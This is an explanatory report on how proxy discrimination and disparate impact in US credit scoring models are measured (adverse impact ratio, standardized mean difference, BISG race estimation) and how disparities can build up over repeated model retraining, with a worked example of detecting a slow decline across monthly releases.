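# Detecting proxy discrimination that builds up over repeated credit model updates

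## What is proxy discrimination in lending, and how do lenders test for it?

US lenders have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets credit and on what terms, and federal law forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits. A lender that makes personal loans might buy its scoring model from an outside vendor, which retrains the model every month on newer repayment records and puts the new version into use. Each version changes the weights of a few variables slightly and scores applicants almost as the last one did. The lender may test the first version for discrimination before it goes live and find the result acceptable. Over the next year, the approval gap between white and Black applicants could still widen slightly with each of the twelve updates, without anyone intending it.

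Whether the lender would notice depends on what its tests measure, and the tests follow from the law.

### Proxies and disparities

Proxy discrimination means treating people differently based on a protected trait by using other variables, alone or combined, that stand in for it. Because American neighborhoods are so segregated, a lender that scores applicants by neighborhood may in effect be scoring them by race, even if it never learns their race.

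The two main federal statutes on lending discrimination are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all types of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers home loans. Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination under these laws. *Disparate treatment* is deciding on the basis of a protected trait, either openly or through a proxy for it. A policy that sorts people by race counts even if the lender meant no harm. Proxy discrimination is therefore a kind of disparate treatment, and a lender cannot defend it by showing that the proxy is good for business. *Disparate impact* is a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and that the lender either cannot justify or could replace with a less harmful one.

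Agencies and courts have never said clearly how close a proxy has to be. The law firm Relman Colfax gives the common understanding in its first report as independent monitor of the online lending platform Upstart, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). A variable is a close proxy if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. Language preference is one of the firm's examples. If knowing that an applicant prefers Spanish improves a forecast of default, the improvement probably comes from the link between language and national origin. A record of missed payments may also be correlated with race, but it would still predict default if every applicant were of the same race.

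Proxies and disparities can each occur without the other. Suppose a model marks down applicants who prefer Spanish, while another variable, such as years at the current address, raises Hispanic applicants' scores by about the same amount. Hispanic and white applicants are then approved at equal rates, but applicants who prefer Spanish and moved recently are still marked down without getting the offsetting increase. A model that uses only income and past repayment, by contrast, will approve fewer Black applicants if those in its pool have lower incomes on average, even though neither variable is a stand-in for race. Relman Colfax therefore treats proxies and disparities as separate risks, to be checked separately. The distinction is somewhat less clear in machine learning, because the models build their own combinations of variables during training. As Relman Colfax notes in its second report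 on Upstart, also from 2021, variables that are innocuous in isolation may produce a disparity together.

### The three steps of a disparate impact analysis

A disparate impact analysis runs in a fixed order:

1. Does the practice disproportionately disadvantage a protected group in a material way?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need? Identifying applicants who are likely to repay is the standard example. A practice that serves no such need is unlawful, and the analysis stops.
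3. If it does serve one, is there a reasonable alternative that would serve the same need with less harm to the group? If there is, the lender may not keep the original.

In credit modeling, the alternative at step 3 is usually another model that serves the lender's legitimate purpose comparably well with a smaller disparity. Practitioners call it a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). A lender that finds a gap at step 1 must go on to steps 2 and 3, but the gap is not in itself a violation.

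Federal regulators have stopped applying disparate impact. In a July 2025 bulletin, *Fair Lending*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also dropped it from its ECOA rules, a change that took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

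In step 1, when the model is fully automated, analysts normally compare the raw outcomes of the two groups, without adjusting for credit score, income or anything else. Adjustment makes sense when a human loan officer decides, because it shows whether the officer treated similar applicants alike. But when a model decides, adjustment can hide the discrimination being tested for. If analysts control for a risk score, they assume that the score is justified, when another score might predict default just as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

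Step 2 often includes a check that the model predicts repayment about equally well within each group. Relman Colfax treats failing this check as a serious warning, but doesn't consider passing it enough to rule out discrimination. A model can be reasonably accurate for every group and still approve far fewer applicants from one of them when a better alternative is available.

### Measuring the gap

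For yes-or-no decisions the usual measure is the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the protected group}}{\text{approval rate of the control group}}$$

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 400 Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 50%, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. An AIR of 1 means equal approval rates, and lower values mean a larger disadvantage for Black applicants.

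For prices, credit limits and raw scores, which fall along a range, analysts use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average for the protected group} - \text{average for the control group}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcome among all applicants}}$$

If Black borrowers receive an average interest rate of 19.5% and white borrowers 18%, and rates across all applicants have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the figure comparable across products, because a 1.5-point gap counts as larger when applicants pay similar rates than when rates vary widely. Lenders also use the SMD on raw scores when the score is only one factor in the final decision.

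Analysts then test whether the gap is *statistically significant*, meaning larger than chance alone would likely produce. For approval rates, they commonly use a Z-test, which measures the gap in standard deviations of the differences expected from chance. A gap of more than two standard deviations counts as significant. The gap in the example above is about 3.4 standard deviations. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, it would be about 1.1, and the lender could not rule out chance. For prices, analysts use a t-test and count a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant.

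*Practical significance* concerns the size of a gap, which matters because even a trivial gap is statistically significant under the Z-test if there are enough applicants. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule of thumb, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring and which treats an AIR below 0.80 as cause for concern. Relman Colfax used stricter limits for Upstart's model, an AIR below 0.90 or an SMD above 0.30, and reported that many financial institutions use the same limits internally. (Where a higher number is better for the applicant, the SMD limit becomes −0.30.) The example AIR of 0.83 therefore passes the four-fifths rule but fails Relman Colfax's limit, while the SMD of 0.25 passes. The firm argues for stricter limits because a credit model is easy to vary. A modeler can change an input, rebuild the model, and measure both accuracy and disparity,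 which is harder to do precisely with a hiring interview.

None of these thresholds is legally binding on lenders, and courts disagree on whether a plaintiff has to show practical significance. Lenders can also use a threshold to choose among alternative models. Relman Colfax gives a hypothetical in which a new model would raise the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lower the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If any decline disqualified a model, Black applicants would miss a large gain because of a very small decline for women. Under a threshold of 0.90, the decline would not disqualify the model because the AIR for women would still be above 0.90.

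### Supplying the missing race data

These calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect race and ethnicity, but for most other credit, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally prohibits lenders from asking. The standard method these lenders use instead is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and address.

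The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the procedure. The analyst looks up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population and gives the racial and ethnic breakdown of each name. The analyst then maps the address to a small census area, finds what share of each group's national population lives there, and combines the two with Bayes' theorem:

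$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\, q(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid s)\, q(g \mid r')}$$

Here $p(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $q(g \mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ that lives in area $g$. The sum runs over all six census categories. The CFPB illustrates the calculation with a person named Smith in California, using the whole state in place of the small area. Of all Smiths, 22.22% are Black, and 6.03% of Black Americans live in California. Dividing the product of these shares, 0.0134, by the sum for all six groups, 0.0806, gives a 16.6% probability that this Smith is Black. The probability falls from 22.22% because California has relatively few Black residents. The probability that Smith is Hispanic rises from 1.6% to 5.4% because the state has relatively many Hispanic residents.

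The formula is valid only if, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also relies on incomplete data. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their less common names.

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the reported race. In 95% of comparisons between a random Black applicant and a random applicant who was not Black, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black. That is good for ranking applicants, but BISG is much weaker at labeling them. Of the 11,871 applicants who reported being Black, only 39% received a probability of 80% or more, and 12% received one below 10%. This is partly because Black and white Americans share many surnames as a result of slavery,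 so a surname is less informative for Black applicants than for Hispanic or Asian applicants. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, cites findings that BISG also often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white.

An analyst still has to turn the probabilities into approval rates. One common way is to count applicants as Black only if their probability of being Black is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, that rule would have missed 61% of the Black applicants. The other common way, which Relman Colfax used for Upstart, is to divide each applicant among the groups in proportion to the probabilities. A person with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half an applicant in each group.

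The proportional method can hide real disparities. In a town where every applicant has a 50% probability of being Black, a lender might approve 50% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. Each decision counts half toward each group, so the estimated approval rate is 55% for both and the gap disappears. Real data are never that extreme, but the error runs in the same direction. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain that the method is accurate only if race is unrelated to approval among applicants with the same surname and address, which is rarely plausible in lending. McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, warn that accurate predictions of race do not guarantee accurate estimates of disparity, and that the common methods often understate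 it.

These errors can be as large as the gap between the 0.80 and 0.90 thresholds. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, Fisher and colleagues found that proportional weighting with standard BISG probabilities estimated the Black-white AIR with a root mean square error of about 10.6 percentage points. Their own method, a regression on surname-based probabilities that also accounts for income, cut the error to about 2.2 points.

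*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of inferring race in actual lending decisions, using small business loan applications from the online marketplace Lendio for 2017 to 2019. About 12,000 applicants were classified once with BISG and once from LinkedIn photographs. In a separate set of loans, the photo-based classifications matched self-reported race far better than BISG did. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points using photographs but only 1.3 using BISG, so a regulator relying on BISG would have missed 43% of the gap.

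There is reason to doubt that BISG's error is constant, which matters even to a lender that only wants to compare this month's release with last month's. A constant error would do little harm to that comparison. But Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG tends to misclassify other applicants as Black in poorer areas with larger Black populations, and to misclassify Black applicants as non-Black in richer areas. An update that approved more white applicants in mostly Black neighborhoods would therefore raise the *measured* approval rate for Black applicants without changing the true one.

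### What lenders do in practice

Lenders keep their fair lending work confidential, and so do the regulators who examine it, so outsiders long knew little about how the whole process worked. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides the first empirical account. The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, current and former regulators, and third parties such as vendors, from dozens of organizations.

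Every participant who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team and a formal procedure. The team usually starts by sorting models by risk, and those that directly affect consumers, above all approval and pricing models, get the deepest testing. Reviewers then ask whether each input variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of what modelers may use. The team tests high-risk models for disparities with measures such as the adverse impact ratio and the standardized mean difference. If the gap exceeds the lender's threshold, the team looks for a less discriminatory alternative, most often by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. One participant, who had been both a regulator and an engineer, dismissed this as "an old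 school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest among those that lose no more than 1 or 2% in performance.

Practice varies widely within that outline. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's historical default rates and considers the risk low if the model does not widen the historical gap. Unlike the raw comparison of approval rates described above, this standard requires no further explanation for a gap as large as the old one. Another lawyer's firm often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit data, because it is confident it could defend such a model as common practice. Most testing covers race and sex but not the other protected traits. Participants attributed much of the variation to regulators, who expected tests but never specified them. The CFPB's paper on BISG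 was an exception, and most of the industry adopted that method. Black and colleagues see a drawback even in this, because an accepted estimate gives lenders a reason not to collect the real data where they could.

Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for fairness. The builders see no data on race or sex, and often don't see the test results either. Lawyers favor this separation because a modeler who considers race when adjusting a model might commit disparate treatment while trying to fix disparate impact. But it slows repairs, and one engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Some institutions have loosened the rule slightly. One gives its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because it fears someone could infer the demographic data by trying 150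 versions. Such a limit would be harder to work with for a model that changes every month than for one that changes every few years.

The fairness team's role is mostly advisory, and business executives make the decisions. Participants described modelers who rejected any alternative model that was not exactly as accurate as the original, even if the difference was in the sixth decimal place. Two participants found this inconsistent because the same lenders let a model's accuracy drop before retraining it. One vendor said the permitted drop may be 2.5 or 5%.

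Participants said they keep doing this work because regulators may examine them. Regulators who supervise lenders can inspect them routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and several participants said they worried far more about the next examination than about lawsuits. This gives lenders a motive to document their searches, but not necessarily to reduce disparities, as some participants admitted.

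Black and colleagues interviewed no state regulators and nobody from smaller institutions. People discussing a legally sensitive job may have described their employers too favorably, and the interviews predate much of the recent change in federal policy. The study is good evidence of how large lenders organize their testing, but it does not measure how much disparity the testing removes.

All of these procedures start with a finished model. Relman Colfax describes the usual sequence, in which developers optimize a model for performance and only then does the disparity review begin. The variable list, the AIR, the SMD and the memo on alternatives all describe that one version, run on one set of applicants. A lender that relies on them later is assuming that the model it tested is still the one in use. That assumption holds for a scorecard that stays unchanged for years, but only until the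 first update if a vendor retrains the model every month.

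## How does bias build up over updates, and has it been observed?

Almost every update changes a lender's disparities a little, but most of these changes don't accumulate. A gap builds up only if successive changes go in the same direction. If each monthly update lowers the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants by 0.01, the ratio is 0.12 lower after a year. If the lender instead trains each release from scratch, and chance alone puts its AIR about 0.01 above or below 0.90, the twelfth release will be about as close to 0.90 as the first. In an intermediate case, each release adjusts the previous one and keeps its errors. Random changes then accumulate, but only with the square root of their number. After twelve updates the AIR would typically be about 0.035 from where it started ($0.01 \times \sqrt{12}$), and as likely above as below.

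### Retraining on the lender's own approvals

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them. This gap in the data, which researchers call *selective labels*, affects every retraining. Some lenders train only on approved applicants. More often, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), lenders also estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the data, a practice called reject inference.

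A simplified example shows how the missing data can widen a gap. A lender divides applicants into segments, for instance by occupation and length of credit history, and approves a segment if no more than 10% of its borrowers defaulted in the previous round. The true default rate is 8% in every segment, so none should be rejected. But the large segments have 750 loans per round and the small ones only 80. By chance alone, the observed default rate exceeds 10% in about one in fifty large segments and one in five small ones. The lender stops lending to those segments, so it never gets the data that would reveal the mistake. Half of Black applicants but only a tenth of white applicants belong to small segments, so these mistakes exclude a larger share of Black applicants.

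| Retraining | Small segments open | Large segments open | Black approval rate | White approval rate | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 89% | 96% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 80% | 93% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 51% | 94% | 73% | 90% | 0.81 |

Nobody's repayment behavior changes during the three rounds. The errors are random, but only errors against applicants last. If the lender wrongly approves a risky segment, the defaults show up in the next round's data and it can correct the mistake, but a wrongly rejected segment produces no repayment data. These selective labels turn random errors into a bias against the group with fewer borrowers per segment.

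Real models are less brittle than this because they estimate the risk of a closed segment from similar open ones. A lender can also approve a few applicants below its cutoff to see how they repay. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) recommends doing this within limits, since some of those applicants will default.

The assumption that minority applicants' data are noisier has some support. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) compared predicted with actual defaults. Predictions based only on VantageScore, a common US credit score, had a mean squared error of 0.092 for non-minority borrowers and 0.146 for minority borrowers. A machine learning method cut the errors to 0.077 and 0.124 but left most of the difference, and giving both groups equal weight in training did not help. Some of the difference would remain even with perfect risk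 estimates, because squared error is larger where defaults are more common.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage from selective labels using rare data from the lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. It also simulated repeated rounds of approving loans and retraining the model. In the simulation, a lender that checked its model against approved borrowers would have expected about 1.4% of its loans to go bad, when the true figure for new applicants was about 21%. Retraining on a lender's own approvals does not necessarily make a model worse, however, because the simulated model improved as its data grew, although it never performed as well as one trained on all applicants' outcomes. The experiments measured accuracy and profit but not the gap between groups, which could have grown or shrunk.

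Selective labels can also hide a gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else, using 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. The study simulated the funding decisions and defaults to give every applicant a known outcome. Measuring the gap in predicted risk among funded applicants only made it look too small for every method tested. The AIR avoids this error because it also counts rejected applicants, but any check that needs repayment records is exposed to it.

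A model trained on biased lending decisions can end up with the opposite bias, as Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Suppose loan officers hold Black applicants to a higher standard and rely partly on unrecorded impressions. The Black applicants they approve are then better risks than their files suggest. A model trained on those borrowers' repayment will rate Black applicants more highly than it would have if the officers had been fair. The basic theorem applies to a model that includes race as an input, which US lenders may not use. The officers' prejudice does carry over if the model predicts past approvals instead of repayment, or if the lender counts every rejected applicant as a default. Counting them all as defaults was also the least accurate of the ten methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared on Monedo's data.

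The reversal depends on unrecorded information, which a fully automated lender should not have. But changing the variables between releases can reintroduce it. If an old release used a variable that the new one is not allowed to use, the old approvals depended on information missing from the new training data.

Lending decisions also change borrowers' credit scores. In the model used by *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. Suppose repayment adds 10 points and default costs 80. Approved borrowers with a 95% chance of repaying gain 5.5 points on average, while those with an 85% chance lose 3.5. If a lender wrongly rejects reliable Black applicants and approves equally reliable white ones, the white borrowers' scores rise on average. The next release of the credit model is then trained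 on data with a real score gap that didn't exist before. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a feature feedback loop, because the decisions change the model's inputs.

Generous approvals can also lead to unfairness later. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that approves two groups at equal rates at launch but becomes unfair as defaults lower one group's scores. Whether this happens depends on the size of the penalty for default and on the approval cutoff. The loop can therefore push steadily in one direction, but the direction varies by case.

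The evidence for this loop comes from simulations. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a ten-point credit score, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from real FICO score distributions but generates the later changes with a formula. Both simulate a single lender whose decisions move everyone's score. In the US market, a borrower's score reflects accounts with many lenders, so one lender's updates would probably affect it much less.

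### New variables and new combinations

Two variables can each be unrelated to race and still predict it together. Suppose half of Black applicants and half of white applicants have a prepaid phone plan, and half of each group bank with a credit union. Neither variable alone helps predict race. But if 90% of Black applicants have both or neither, and 90% of white applicants have exactly one, then anyone who knows both facts can guess an applicant's race correctly 90% of the time in a pool with equal numbers of Black and white applicants. If a vendor added the phone data in March and the banking data in July, the proxy would exist only from July. A model built from decision trees could use this proxy because it can treat the phone plan differently depending on where the applicant banks, while a simple scorecard that adds up points for each variable could not.

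Each real variable usually carries a weak hint about group membership. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) analyzed a credit dataset in which race accounted for between 1.7% and 4.5% of the variation in variables such as income, loan amount and credit score. Training puts weight on such hints only if they improve the forecast, which happens when default rates differ between groups for reasons that the other variables do not capture. Each added hint then tends to lower the same group's scores. Bias from this cause therefore tends to grow as variables are added, at least until those already in the model reveal nearly everything about group membership that helps to predict default.

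Better data can also narrow a gap. For example, rent payment records may help a model identify reliable applicants who have never had a loan. If many of those applicants are Black, the AIR may rise.

The best evidence on the effect of combinations is about one large change, the switch from a traditional model to machine learning. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a study of mortgage data in which the switch increased disparities both between and within racial and ethnic groups. This happened mainly because the new model was flexible in finding statistical relationships, not because any input resembled a protected trait. The finding is consistent with the model inferring race from combinations of inputs, but also with the model measuring risk more finely when the groups differed in risk. It does not show which explanation is correct, or what happens when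 a lender adds variables a few at a time.

An update can also expose an existing bias. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that opposing biases can cancel out in the totals, as in the earlier example of applicants who prefer Spanish. If a routine update drops the offsetting variable, the gap appears all at once.

### Many equally accurate models

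Retraining can change a disparity even if nothing else has changed. Modelers often find that many different models predict about equally well overall while disagreeing about individual people, which statisticians call *model multiplicity* or the Rashomon effect. Coston and colleagues define the set of good models as every model $f$ whose average error stays within a small margin $\delta$ of an existing model $\tilde{f}$:

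$$\text{loss}(f) \le (1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\tilde{f})$$

Similarly accurate models can differ widely in their disparities, as a study of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows. Among simple models with an error within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference between the average risk predicted for Black and white defendants ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS itself. A lender that retrains on a slightly different sample, or even from a different random starting point, may likewise get a model with similar accuracy but a different disparity.

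*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that choosing a model on accuracy alone rarely gives one that also does well on fairness, based on between 250 and 464 models trained on each of several datasets, including one of mortgage applications. Models probably vary less at a large lender. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that credit models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and predicts that models will vary less from one training run to the next when the sample is larger.

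Multiplicity is noise as long as the lender draws each release from the same set of candidates, because a low AIR in one release doesn't make a low AIR in the next more likely. Even always choosing the most accurate candidate would shift the AIR of every release by about the same amount, so the gap wouldn't grow with each update. The noise can accumulate if the lender compares each release only with the previous one and accepts any small decline in AIR. Statisticians who study drug trials call this pattern bio-creep.

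### A fixed model in a changing world

Disparities can also change when the lender does not update the model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, introduced the term *fairness drift* for this in medicine. They studied 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013, without race as an input, to predict which patients would die, return to the hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days. They then measured each model's performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

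They ran two versions of each model and left one unchanged. For the other, an automatic detector tracked how well predicted risks matched actual outcomes across all patients combined, and triggered a correction when the match got worse. This led to two updates of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model. The updates adjusted the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the models.

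The updates affected the gaps in different ways:

- The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating brought it back to about its first level for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia.
- For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved accuracy for both, but the gap between them still widened over the decade.
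- The original pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap with women. Updating helped men more, and so left a larger gap than in the original model in later years.

The pneumonia model is the closest of these cases to a bias that builds up through repeated updates, since the racial gap in accuracy was still growing after four corrections. The detector monitored only the population as a whole, which was 79% white and 91% male, so it could not have detected a problem confined to a small group. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They also measured prediction errors rather than decisions such as approvals, so the gaps they found cannot be converted into an AIR.

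The clearest measurement of drift caused by a market comes from property tax. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates the value of each home and taxes the owner in proportion. It reassesses a third of its territory each year, so an estimate normally stands for three years while prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied what happened when the county replaced its old regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine learning model and richer data. The new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

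Liu's main measure is the slope $\beta$ in

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{assessed value}}{\text{sale price}}\right) = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{sale price})$$

estimated among homes in the same township. A slope of zero means that the county assesses cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their price. A negative slope means that it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so their owners pay too large a share of the tax. At a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for half as much as another is assessed at a fraction of its price about 38% higher.

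In Chicago the slope was about −0.43 in 2020, and the new model raised it by 0.216 on average over the next two years, which removed about half of the problem. The average assessment error fell from 40% to 28%. The p-value for the slope is 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification. This evidence is weak despite the sample of 176,567 sales, because the comparison involves only three regions. In the northern suburbs, where the old assessments were already fairly accurate, Liu found no clear change in the slope.

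The southern suburbs started out about as unequal as Chicago, with a slope of −0.46 in 2017. The slope then moved to −0.38 before the county changed the model or any home's 2017 assessed value. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Cheap homes had been assessed too high, and rising prices brought their market values closer to those assessments. A reassessment in 2020, before the new model, moved the slope only another 0.02 toward zero.

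The new model introduced in 2023 had no measurable effect on the slope, with Liu's estimates ranging from −0.03 to 0.01. Part of the problem had already disappeared, and the boom in the cheap neighborhoods ended that year. The model had set values at the level prices had reached, which turned out to be too high in the neighborhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

In this case the drift was an improvement, and it reversed when the market did. A moving market can push a disparity in one direction for years, but the direction depends on which segments move faster. Updating did not compound the drift. Liu measured the part of the slope that comes from differences between neighborhoods, and all seven reassessments since 2019 brought it to within about 0.1 of zero, whatever it had been before.

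Liu argues that the same mechanism applies to credit pricing and other systems that hold their outputs fixed between updates. The mechanism fits loan approvals less closely, because a lender scores each new applicant on current data and only the model's weights stay fixed. Liu could check every assessment against a sale price, while a lender waits months or years to learn whether a loan was good and never learns this for applicants it rejected. The study measures inequality by home price and by the racial makeup of neighborhoods, not by the race of owners.

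### Cutoffs and other rules around the model

An approval depends on the score, the cutoff the lender chooses, and any overlays, which are rules that override the score, such as a minimum income. The lender can change the cutoff or overlays at any time without releasing a new version of the model.

Suppose credit scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 in each group, and average 700 for white applicants and 680 for Black applicants. At a cutoff of 620, the lender approves 84% of white applicants and 77% of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.92. Raising the cutoff in three steps of 20 points lowers the AIR to 0.89, 0.87 and then 0.84. No applicant's score has changed, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) of the scores stays at about −0.25, which is within Relman Colfax's limit. A lender that tested only the scores would therefore miss the fall in AIR.

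A series of tightenings therefore lowers the AIR, and loosening raises it again. The AIR can also change when the cutoff stays fixed, because applicants' scores change. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* notes that average FICO scores in the US have been rising, which makes fixed cutoffs outdated. In the example, with a fixed cutoff, a 20-point rise in everyone's score would have the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 20 points, so the AIR would rise. If only white applicants' scores rose, the AIR would fall.

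Cook County offers some evidence on overlays. In 2021 its staff added a step after the model that shifted whole bands of predicted values toward actual sale prices, partly to keep the assessments from overburdening cheap homes. They dropped the step from 2022 on. Chicago's slope was −0.45 under the old system in 2018, −0.21 in 2021, and −0.29 at the next reassessment in 2024, so about two-thirds of the improvement from 2018 to 2021 remained without the step. The market had also moved between 2021 and 2024, and Liu could not isolate the step's effect.

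### Evidence from lending

There is very little direct evidence that bias builds up over updates of a credit model. John's study, which comes closest in design, covers loans from 2015 to 2024, retraining a model every year on all earlier years and testing it on the next. The racial gap in favorable predictions fluctuated between about 1 and 3 percentage points rather than growing steadily, with the largest shifts in 2020 and 2021.

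This result is weak evidence. John describes the dataset as "built to mirror real economic and demographic changes" and does not name its source. It includes a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021, in which unemployment rises from about 5% to more than 15%. The models also seem to have flagged very few borrowers as likely to default at the cutoff John used, and if nearly everyone passes, the gap in approval rates cannot be large.

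Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used real data on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to compare several policies for updating a model that predicts default, from never retraining it to retraining it every year. Updating only when the data had shifted enough gave steadier performance than retraining every year and cost about 73% less. But they tracked how well the model ranked borrowers and how accurate its probabilities were, and did not measure gaps between groups.

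Relman Colfax's reports on Upstart, which tested a model that kept changing, seem to be the only published series of disparity measurements across successive releases of a real credit model. Some lenders probably have similar series in confidential files. The case that small disparities accumulate in lending rests mostly on known mechanisms, simulations, and measurements from hospitals and property tax. Nobody has shown how often or how fast this happens at lenders.

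## Can a disparate impact test at each update catch a slow rise?

A disparate impact test at each update can catch a slow rise, but only if the lender compares each release with a baseline that does not change with the model. Common software does not do this automatically. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used fairness toolkits, each report on an evaluation at a single point in time. A lender that runs such a report after every update gets separate results and still has to decide how to compare them.

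### Twelve small steps

Suppose a lender updates its credit model every month for a year. Each month, 2,000 people from the protected group and 8,000 from the control group apply. The control group's approval rate stays at 60%, while the protected group's starts at 57% and falls by half a percentage point with each of the twelve updates, to 51%. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) so falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

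Even if the model never changed, the gap would differ from month to month because different people apply. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. For a change in the gap between two months, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_p} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_p} + \frac{2q(1-q)}{n_c}}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the protected group's approval rates in the two months, $q$ is the control group's rate, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the monthly numbers of applicants. Here it comes to about 1.75 percentage points, so one update's half-point fall is only 0.3 standard errors.

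| Release | Protected group's approval rate | AIR | Fall since last release (standard errors) | Fall since starting month (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 57.0% | 0.95 | – | – |
| 1 | 56.5% | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 0.92 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 53.5% | 0.89 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 52.0% | 0.87 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 51.0% | 0.85 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

Comparing each release with the last one is almost useless. A lender that flags any fall of more than two standard errors would flag a true half-point fall about 4% of the time. It would also flag a fall about 2% of the time when nothing had changed, so a flag would be weak evidence of a real fall.

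The lender does much better by comparing each release with a reference release, a fixed earlier version that it has already tested. If the reference is the version from the starting month, the lender has a 92% chance of flagging release 12, but only about a 50% chance of flagging release 7, where the expected fall is two standard errors.

The lender can also compare each month's AIR with a fixed limit instead of with earlier months. The AIR falls below 0.90 at release 7, but chance moves the measured figure by about 0.02 in a typical month, so the alarm could come somewhat earlier or later. The AIR stays above the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.80 all year. How soon a fixed limit triggers an alarm also depends on the starting AIR. If the AIR had started at 0.99, it would have stayed above 0.90 until release 11, while the fall since the starting month would still have reached two standard errors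 at release 7.

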